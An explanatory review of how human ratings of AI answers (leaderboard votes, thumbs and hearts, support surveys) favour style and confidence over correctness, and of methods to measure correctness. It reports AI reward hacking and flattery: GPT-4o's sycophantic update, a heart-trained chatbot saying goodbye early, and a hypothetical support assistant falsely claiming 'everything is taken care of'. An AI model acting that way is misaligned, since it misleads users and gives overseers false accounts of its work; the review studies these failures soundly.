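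The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early because users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A shop's chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could similarly learn to overuse "everything is taken care of" if satisfied customers mostly pressed the button after reading that phrase.

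The chatbot's tone also became more cheerful, but its replies hardly changed in length. The researchers had checked beforehand that the reward model had little preference for long replies, which suggests that developers can avoid a side effect if they know to look for it.

Han and colleagues found that the heart reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The separate safety reward limited the consequences. The chatbot refused reasonable requests about as often as before (14.6% with the largest weight, against 14.9%), but its rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.7%.

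The paper does not report how the replies' factual accuracy changed, and the helpfulness score that fell came from another reward model rather than an answer key. The test therefore can't show whether users accepted more wrong answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there is often no correct answer and a warmer tone may be what the user wanted.

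## Records from leaderboards, chat products and customer support

Most records of how people rate AI answers lack a controlled comparison like Meta's test of hearts. People vote on a leaderboard, press a thumbs-up button or fill in a survey after a support chat, and analysts later try to work out what influenced them. But these raters usually have real questions of their own, and there can be millions of ratings.

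### How Arena corrects for style

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the researchers who then ran Arena added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula behind its ranking:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((β_A − β_B) + γ × Δstyle)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, Δstyle is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the weight voters give that difference. The fit estimates the strengths and γ together. Because every model has its own β, the estimate of γ depends mainly on how votes change when the same two models are compared again and one writes a longer answer than usual.

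Suppose model A is stronger than model B by 0.2, and its longer, neater answers add 0.5 for style. A wins σ(0.7), or 67%, of the votes. With style held equal, it would win σ(0.2), or 55%. If A were weaker than B by 0.2, it would still win σ(0.3), or 57%, and a ranking that didn't correct for style would put the weaker model first.

LMSYS measured each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each feature, it divided the difference between two answers by the sum of their values, so a 40-token answer counts as far longer than a 20-token one, but a 520-token answer counts as only slightly longer than a 500-token one. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably due to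 a preference for longer answers. If the length weight is per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer on this measure than an equally strong rival's would win about 56% of votes.

The correction greatly changed some models' positions in the August 2024 ranking. Models can share a rank. The "hard prompts" subset contains more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall rank, before → after | Rank on hard prompts, before → after |
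|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, which fell furthest here, are small versions of larger models. Perhaps a small model can copy a large one's layout more easily than its knowledge, though the votes can't confirm this.

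LMSYS warned that longer answers may also have more substance. A model that writes out its reasoning on a hard problem produces a longer answer and often a better one, and the formula then attributes to style some votes that were due to the reasoning. In the invented case, if 0.3 of the style term came from useful explanation, A's fair win rate would be σ(0.5), or 62%, instead of 55%. Votes alone can't show how much of the style term came from useful explanation. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials, and rewriting the same answer at two lengths would be another way to find out.

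The correction doesn't adjust for factual errors either. If two answers have the same length and layout and voters prefer the false one, its model gets full credit for the vote.

In 2025 Arena added emojis and tone to the features. An AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. With the new features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

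Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to "roast" them and then vote for it when it does. The request affects both the tone and the vote, so it is hard to isolate the effect of tone. A cheerful answer may also be a better answer, or may just bring better news. Arena describes the analysis as observational for reasons like these.

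Neither set of features counts hedges or boosters, so the results don't show whether a word like "definitely" gets an answer more votes. Arena could test for an association, since the formula can include any feature that a program can count. LMSYS suggested adding words associated with refusals.

Arena has kept adjusting the method. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 it set the leaderboard for search-based answers to use the ordinary formula, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study how. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the formula, much as it had for length.

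Arena's *Product Changelog* announces a July 2026 feature that ranks models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, so votes now influence rankings in another way. Unless Arena corrects those reward models separately, they could reproduce the voters' tastes.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The experimental Maverick caused a public argument in April 2025 because Meta had customized it to appeal to human raters. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta should have made the customization clearer and had not interpreted the leaderboard's policy as expected. Arena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, said it would add Meta's publicly downloadable version, and changed its rules.

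Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and ratings to AI developers, gives an example of the experimental model's style. When asked the time, the model replied with bold text, emojis and a list of options, but didn't give the time. The complaint is a little unfair because a chatbot with no clock can't tell the time, but the model could have said so in one sentence.

Comparing the scores of the experimental and public versions would show roughly how many votes the customization gained, but not whether the gain came from the emojis, the length, the friendliness or some other change.

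A developer can also get an inflated score without changing a model's style. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private testing on Arena, where developers could try several versions of a model and report only selected scores. If a developer tests four equally good versions, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. The paper also argues that unequal access to Arena's data lets some developers fit their models too closely to the leaderboard.

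Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score "preliminary" if it tested the model anonymously before release, and the label stays until the model collects enough new votes after release. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to models generally available to the public. These rules make it harder to enter a version made specially for the leaderboard, but a developer can still train the public version to win votes.

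### The dispute over what Arena's votes reward

Surge AI argues that Arena's voters favor presentation over accuracy, and that a developer can climb the ranking with longer answers, heavier formatting and emojis. It examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so the rectangular pan holds almost twice as much at equal depth.

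Surge's 52% disagreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how Surge chose the votes and whether its judges knew which answer had won. If every vote had a clear winner, picking winners by coin toss would produce disagreement about half the time, so taken literally, the figure would mean that votes contain no information about quality as Surge sees it. But a sample with many disputed votes would produce a high rate of disagreement even if most voters were careful. Surge also says that voters skim for two seconds and that Arena has no quality control. Surge offers no timing data, and since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. That filter would catch someone clicking at random, but probably not someone who sincerely prefers a confident answer.

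Surge and Arena both have a commercial interest in the argument, since Surge sells expert ratings and Arena sells evaluations based on its users.

Arena generally considers style a legitimate part of quality. In its July 2026 announcement of a factuality ranking, Arena writes that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well. It accepts that a stylish answer can hide errors and proposes to look for them directly.

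The analysis used a random sample of about 130,000 comparisons from ordinary chat and 40,000 from search. Software split the answers into separate claims, and AI agents searched the web to estimate the probability that each claim was true. Ordinary chat answers contained five checkable claims on average, of which 87% were true. Search answers contained nearly ten, of which 89% were true.

At these rates, if errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim, and a search answer with ten would have a 69% chance. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the real chances are likely lower. Even so, a voter who checks nothing will often choose between answers that contain mistakes.

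Models' scores for winning votes had only a weak positive correlation with their scores for factuality. Most of the voters' favorite models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or stayed level, Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, and Meta's muse-spark-1.1 fell sharply. Arena suggests that a long answer full of facts can seem thorough and win a vote while containing more errors.

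This is better evidence than Surge's examples because the sample is large and random. But a correlation across models doesn't show how voters choose between two particular answers. If most models are about equally accurate, the correlation could be weak even if voters usually prefer the more accurate answer when the difference is clear. Arena could check this with its existing data by calculating how often the answer with the higher share of true claims won the vote.

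The measure also misses part of correctness, because an answer can be entirely true without addressing the question. Arena's formula allows for this by combining factuality results with human votes. If only one of two answers makes checkable claims, that answer ties when its claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false. An answer of "I don't know" therefore never loses on factuality, although voters can still vote against it.

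Factuality makes up 25% of the combined score. Arena explains in *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) that a higher weight would favour answers that say very little, and that the fact-checking is "very pedantic". Visitors have to switch on the combined ranking, so the default ranking leaves out factuality.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its GPT-4o update

Leaderboard votes affect a model only if its developer chooses to pursue them. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used users' ratings directly in training. It described what went wrong in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

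The model already learned from several rewards, including a primary one that had limited flattery. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory of users and how recent its data was. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while users' thumbs ratings score it two points above. If thumbs ratings carry 10% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. If they carry 40%, it trails by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so training favours flattery even though users' tastes haven't changed.

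Several checks could have stopped the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared tests of mathematics, coding, chat and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some said the behaviour felt slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

Some experts worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers. Some of its researchers were also working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, and they did not directly block a release.

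OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI began withdrawing the model on Monday and finished about a day later.

OpenAI then said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It promised to test for sycophancy, to give more weight to expert testers and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would change how it uses feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help when users discover a problem later, as the customer does when her refund never arrives, but not when they never discover the error.

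OpenAI says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, but reports no comparison of the same update with and without the reward based on thumbs ratings. It is also unclear how much the company had used these ratings before, since it describes them in the first post as a normal part of teaching its models and in the second as an additional signal. OpenAI doesn't say in either post whether answers became less accurate. The episode is good evidence that a release process relying on user approval can miss flattery, but it doesn't show that raters accepted more false answers.

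Developers can look for sycophancy without using satisfaction ratings. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and gave praise only when it was deserved. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The overall rate can thus be much lower than the rates on particular subjects, including subjects on which users can rarely check the advice. These figures don't show what caused the behaviour.

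### Who answers a satisfaction survey

Customer support produces another large set of ratings. After a support chat, the company often asks the customer for a score from 1 to 5 and uses the average to measure customer satisfaction. Two 2026 studies from Dimension Labs, a company whose software analyses customer conversations, examine these scores in unusual detail. The studies also argue for the company's own method, so their claims about how well it works warrant some caution.

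Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, examined 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers rated 3,911 of them, or 5.55%. Of those ratings, 2,755 were fives and 355 were threes or lower. Customers who left ratings had slightly longer conversations and sounded somewhat more positive than those who didn't.

*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) found a similar response rate at a consumer-goods firm, where customers rated 537 of 8,880 support contacts. The researchers had GPT-4.1 estimate each customer's satisfaction from the conversation. The estimates averaged 3.62 for rated contacts and 2.91 for unrated ones. If the estimates are right, a company that looks only at its surveys will overestimate its customers' satisfaction, and a model trained on the ratings will learn mostly from the happier customers.

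The size of the gap is uncertain. The model's estimates for unrated contacts can't be checked against customers' own scores, and few unhappy customers left ratings that could be used to test the model. At least 432 of the 537 ratings came from the chat assistant, while the full set also included phone calls, so the two groups may also have contacted the firm in different ways.

Estimating satisfaction from conversations is an imperfect substitute for asking customers. In Potteiger's study, GPT-5.4's estimates correlated with customers' ratings at 0.47, better than the 0.36 for a simple label of positive, neutral or negative tone. But the estimates identified only 31% of the conversations that customers rated 3 or lower. One customer, charged twice for a donation, discussed it politely enough for the model to predict a 4, but gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

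### Satisfaction with the outcome and with the handling

A customer can be pleased with how an agent treated her even if she didn't get her refund. Hong and Potteiger tried to separate the two by having GPT-4.1 give one score for the agent's handling and another for the outcome. The instructions said that a caring agent who couldn't fix the problem should still get a high score for handling.

The two scores were strongly correlated, at 0.84. Each also had a correlation of 0.64 with the customer's own rating, so neither explained that rating better than the other. The scores may be similar because contacts that go well tend to go well in every respect. But one model produced both scores in a single reading, which may have made them more alike. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

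The researchers read all 83 rated chats in which the model's estimate of overall satisfaction differed from the customer's score by at least two points. In 29 of them, the chat had not resolved the problem, but the customer's score was much higher than the model's estimate. One customer had applied for a free sample and heard nothing. The assistant passed on the request, gave a case number and said to expect a reply within two working days, and the customer rated the chat 5.

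High ratings for unresolved problems therefore don't always mean that customers were misled. These customers knew they didn't yet have what they wanted, and they seem to have been rating the next step. Participants in Nahar's experiment rated bare refusals close to the minimum, which suggests that a clear handover can make a large difference. The 29 chats can't show how often it does, because the researchers looked only at cases of strong disagreement. The 5 from the customer with the case number would also stay in the records even if nobody ever replied.

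In another 23 chats, GPT-4.1 instead overestimated the customer's satisfaction. The assistant was fluent and polite throughout these chats but didn't finish what the customer had asked for. In one, a customer asked where to buy a particular product, and the assistant kept giving general guidance. GPT-4.1 predicted a rating of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

Hong and Potteiger report that the correlation between the model's estimates and customers' ratings rises from 0.65 to 0.91 without the chats where the two differed most. The 0.91 is weak evidence of accuracy, because removing disagreements always raises agreement. Hong and Potteiger note that it isn't a validation and that a revised prompt would have to be validated on new ratings.

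In Potteiger's largest group, which made up 62% of the fundraising conversations, the customer reported a problem and the model classified them as satisfied. Potteiger calls this "tolerated friction", but people usually contact support because they have a problem, and many of these customers may have been satisfied because the agent solved it.

Neither study compared the agents' statements with the companies' records. A customer who gave a 5 after being falsely told "everything is taken care of" therefore looks the same in the data as one whose problem was solved. The Amazon researchers, who had a database to check, found that satisfaction was unrelated to whether the agent had completed the task, although their raters were onlookers.

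### When the customer simply leaves

Many companies also report a resolution rate, the share of support contacts that ended with the problem solved. To calculate it, they must decide how to count customers who stop replying. Suppose that out of 100 customers, 50 confirm that their problem is solved, 20 say it isn't and 30 stop replying. The resolution rate is 50% if the company counts only confirmed cases, 71% if it leaves out the 30 who stopped replying, and 80% if it assumes their problems were solved.

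Under the last rule, an assistant can raise its resolution rate by getting people to leave. "I've looked into this and everything is taken care of" might get more people to leave than an honest "not yet", which invites another question. If the developer uses the resolution rate as a reward, training could favour wording that claims the problem is solved, even if no customer gives explicit feedback.

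Customers who stop replying may have solved their problem or given up. One customer in Potteiger's study wrote, "I didn't figure it out. I gave up", and rated the conversation 1, although the model had classified the tone as neutral and predicted a 3. A company that treats silence as success would have counted this case as solved if the customer had left no comment or rating.

Customers' later behavior can help distinguish success from giving up. Potteiger looked at whether accounts became inactive after a conversation. The inactivity rate was 89% for customers whom the model classified as unsatisfied but who had reported no specific problem, compared with 56 to 62% for the other groups. But many of the activity dates were earlier than the conversation, so Potteiger treats the result as only suggestive.

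Repeat contacts would be a more direct test. If the refund customer writes again a week later about the same order, the first chat did not solve her problem, whatever rating she gave it. Analysts would need to match contacts by problem as well as by customer, because someone may return with a new question. They would also miss customers who gave up, phoned a different department or asked their bank to reverse the charge, so a low rate of repeat contacts is weaker evidence of success than a high rate is of failure. If a company can look up whether it sent the refund, it should do that first.

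## Tests of ways to separate correctness from perceived quality

A clerk with the account record can check whether the shop has sent a refund, but most AI answers have no such record, or nobody has time to look it up. Developers can still get more information about correctness from raters than a thumbs-up provides, and for some questions they don't need to rely on raters' impressions at all.

### Asking separate questions

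The easiest change is to replace the single thumbs up or down on the rating form with separate questions about whether the reply answers the question, whether it is true, and whether the rater is satisfied. Different people are suited to answer each one. Only the refund customer can judge her own satisfaction, and only the clerk can judge whether the reply is true. Anyone who can see her question can judge whether the reply contains a yes or a no, ideally after being told to watch for dodges, an instruction that helped Rogers and Norton's listeners.

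A separate question can reveal a lot when raters know the answer to it. Peer and Babad's students enjoyed the Doctor Fox lecture, and only a separate question showed that they had learned nothing from it. But raters who can't check a reply have no more evidence about whether it is true than about whether they like it, so a good impression spreads from one rating to the other, which psychologists call a halo effect. Hosking's annotators marked more factual errors in irrelevant replies, even though a different group scored overall quality.

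Adding more raters doesn't remove the halo either. Suppose 90% of people who can't check a false reply call it true when it sounds confident, and 60% call it true when it contains a hedge. Ten times as many raters would make both percentages more precise, but the gap would remain because the added raters would read the same wording. Asking each question to a separate group keeps a person's answer to one question from influencing their answer to another, but raters still don't have the account record they need to check the reply.

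An "unable to judge" option lets raters say when they can't assess an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review survey research showing that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that offering "I don't know" changes the results. They also note that "helpful" means informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, which is a reason to ask narrower questions. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Ratings of plain facts may be steadier, because harm is partly a matter of values.

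Letting raters answer "Not Sure" also leaves gaps in the data. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had three analysts grade each AI answer as correct, incorrect or "Not Sure", and dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no verdict. Those cases were probably harder than the rest, so leaving them out may make the accuracy figure too high. A developer who offers the option should report how often raters use it and send those answers to someone with better information.

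### Correcting user ratings with an expert audit

A developer can also keep the cheap ratings and measure how wrong they are. Suppose users approve 82% of 10,000 answers. The developer picks 400 of the answers at random and has experts check them. Users approved 81% of these 400, but the experts find only 66% correct. User approval was therefore 15 percentage points too high in the sample, and the developer applies the same correction to the full set:

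estimated correctness = 82% + (66% − 81%) = 67%

The sampling error depends on how often users and experts disagree about individual answers. Suppose the 400 answers divide like this:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users approved | 244 | 80 | 324 |
| Users did not approve | 20 | 56 | 76 |
| Total | 264 | 136 | 400 |

Each answer scores −1 if users wrongly approved it, +1 if they wrongly rejected it, and 0 if they agreed with the experts. The average score, −0.15, is the correction. The variance is 0.25 − 0.15² ≈ 0.23, so the standard error is √(0.23/400), or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval for the corrected estimate is roughly 62% to 72%. The table also shows that users approved 80 of the 136 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 59%, plus or minus about 8 points.

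The 10,000 user ratings add almost no precision, because the correction brings in the users' noise along with their information. The experts' 66% on its own also has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, showed that it is best to adjust by only a fraction of the cheap rating, depending on how well it predicts the expensive one. In this example the fraction is about half. The estimate becomes 66.5% and the standard error falls to 2.2 points, so matching the earlier precision would take about one-sixth fewer expert checks.

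Chaganty and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better with the same information. In their own tests on summaries and answers to questions, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by only 7 to 13%. Their automatic ratings came from simple measures such as word overlap, and a modern AI judge should predict expert ratings better. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its ratings with expert labels cannot reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. It also finds that the reduction in practice is smaller.

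The main benefit of an audit is therefore the expert checking itself. The checking has to be repeated for every version of the assistant, since users may mistakenly approve more of a new version's answers. Suppose a new version raises approval from 82% to 86%. With the old correction of 15 points, correctness seems to have risen from 67% to 71%. But a new audit might find a gap of 21 points, which would mean correctness had fallen to 65%. Detecting a fall that small would take many checks. With separate random samples, experts would have to check about 4,400 answers per version to get the margin on the difference down to two points. The audit also corrects only the average, so a reward model trained on the 10,000 ratings would still learn from every mistaken approval.

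Experts make mistakes as well. If they miss a share m of the wrong answers and reject a share f of the correct ones, then

true correctness = (correctness according to experts − m) / (1 − m − f)

If experts miss 20% of errors and reject 5% of correct answers, their estimate that 67% of answers are correct means that about 63% are. A developer can measure both rates by planting errors, as *EduPanel* (2026) did.

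The experts in that study checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. If experts with those error rates judged 67% of answers correct, only about 32% would actually be correct. Judging a lesson is more subjective than checking a refund, so these error rates may not be typical, but they show how much expert error can matter. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds a judge's error rates into the estimate. Such corrections can still fail if experts miss a larger share of the errors in polished answers than of the planted errors, and a larger sample won't fix that.

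### Giving raters sources and explanations

Ordinary raters may also catch more errors if they have the right material. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, gave 162 people answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from conservation research articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

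| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Raters' confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers are calculated from the reported averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, because the people who saw explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers as well as most of the wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the high false approval rate. The people who saw explanations were also as confident as the others, so an "unable to judge" button would probably not have helped them much.

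The explanations had an unfair advantage because Irons and colleagues told the AI to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer. An explanation that gave the case for and against the answer might do less harm. The researchers also excluded articles for which participants had hardly used the material, so the results describe people who look at their sources, which participants in Zheng's experiment often did not do.

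In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found a similar difference between evidence and verdicts. They had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups different parts of this output, and focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest.

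Without help, people judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Search results and quotations raised this to 73.3%. They helped when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped more when the verdict was right (86%, against 71% without help), but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

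The benefit of the quotations disappeared with practice. By a later round, the same pool of raters had improved their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the hard sentences, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence together now lowered accuracy. Developers therefore need to retest an aid as raters gain experience.

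Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people an AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions where the AI's confidence was low, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Participants were answering questions, not rating answers, but the result again suggests that they gained mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers rather than by catching its mistakes.

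Evidence on written critiques is older and mixed. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a 2024 AI critic that outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. None of these experiments varied raters' time, although it is a large part of the cost. At the speeds in the table, checking 10,000 answers would take about 127 hours with whole articles and 92 hours with paragraphs.

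### Letting two AIs argue

A rater who hears only one side may judge more accurately after hearing the other. In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 people in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

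Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the subject, which left plenty of room for improvement. When a single AI argued for one answer, which is closer to what a user normally sees, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Debate did not help in the DeepMind study, where each side made only one argument and raters could search the web anyway. Results for AI judges are also mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues, in which training with debate reduced exploitation of flawed rewards, and work by Wells and colleagues,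 in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

### Reference answers for AI judges

An AI judge can compare an answer with a reference answer that somebody has already verified. Krumdick and colleagues tested how much this helps on questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Judges graded answers with no reference, with a reference they had written themselves, or with one that a person had written or corrected. The table shows their agreement with human graders, where higher is better:

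| Judge and questions | No reference | Judge's own | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3, all questions | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3, questions it got wrong | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Without a human-written reference, the judges were least reliable on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Newer models can answer more of these questions, but they may have the same weakness on harder ones. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that using a judge's own answer as the reference improved grading when that answer was right and worsened it when the answer was wrong, because the judge then marked down correct answers that differed from its own.

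The human graders in Krumdick's study saw the same references as the judges, which may have raised agreement between them. If a reference was wrong, both could make the same mistake. The researchers had each new reference checked at least twice. Such checks matter because 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written references in an existing benchmark were wrong or inconsistent. Creating each new question this carefully took about an hour.

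Giving a judge a reference answer works best when there is only one right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. On 500 pairs of short factual answers, balanced accuracy was 0.645 when the judge had no help, 0.852 when it had background information and 0.919 when it had the reference answer. The result with the reference answer implies that the judge accepted about 12% of wrong answers. Part of the gain comes from simple text matching, because a correct short answer usually repeats the reference.

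The same study found that giving the judge a human-written reference summary hurt its assessments of news summaries. The judge began to reject true sentences that the reference didn't contain, even though many different summaries of an article can be accurate. With the reference alone, it did no better than with no help, so it needs the article itself to assess a summary.

### Rating after the outcome

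The refund customer could rate the assistant a week later, when she knows whether the money has arrived. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested training on such hindsight ratings in *RLHS*, using shopping scenarios like those in *Machine Bullshit*. A simulated shopper talked to an assistant, decided what to buy, and gave feedback only after learning whether the product met the stated requirement. The researchers trained another assistant on feedback given before the shopper learned the outcome.

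The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one assistant or the other. Participants needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. They rated the assistant after deciding and again after buyers learned what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
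| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned products | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test using immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two assistants, and would have slightly favored the one that misled people. Hindsight training also made immediate ratings more informative. They correlated with the value of the decision for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not significantly for the other.

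The simulation relied on the products' true features, so it needed something close to an answer key. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, because the assistant's claims can't change the simulated outcome. That may be true, but a simulator that is wrong about the product will still reward bad advice. The human test also covered only one kind of task and used prewritten replies. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating.

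Real hindsight ratings don't need a simulator, but they arrive late, few people may bother to give them, and they don't reflect errors that users never discover.

### Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence

When a question has an answer key, developers can train a model without asking raters anything. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This removes the reward for sounding good, but it still encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and subtracted a penalty known as the Brier score:

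reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A correct answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. With 60% confidence, the scores are 0.84 and −0.36.

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a model with a stated confidence of 60% scores 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36 on average. With a stated confidence of 90%, it scores only 0.27. A model's average score is highest when its stated confidence equals its true chance of being right, p, and that score is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also scores higher on average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

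The points for correctness are essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Under some other penalties, this strategy can still score better than an honest answer, even when correct answers earn a point. With a logarithmic penalty, for example, an honest answer that has a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

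Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Questions | Measure | Correctness reward only | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | Accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Similar to training | Calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
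| Similar to training | Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar | Accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar | Calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar | Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The improvement in discrimination matters most to users, because stated confidence then helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. The methods Leng's team tested reduced calibration error without improving discrimination. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, without changing its training, reduced calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

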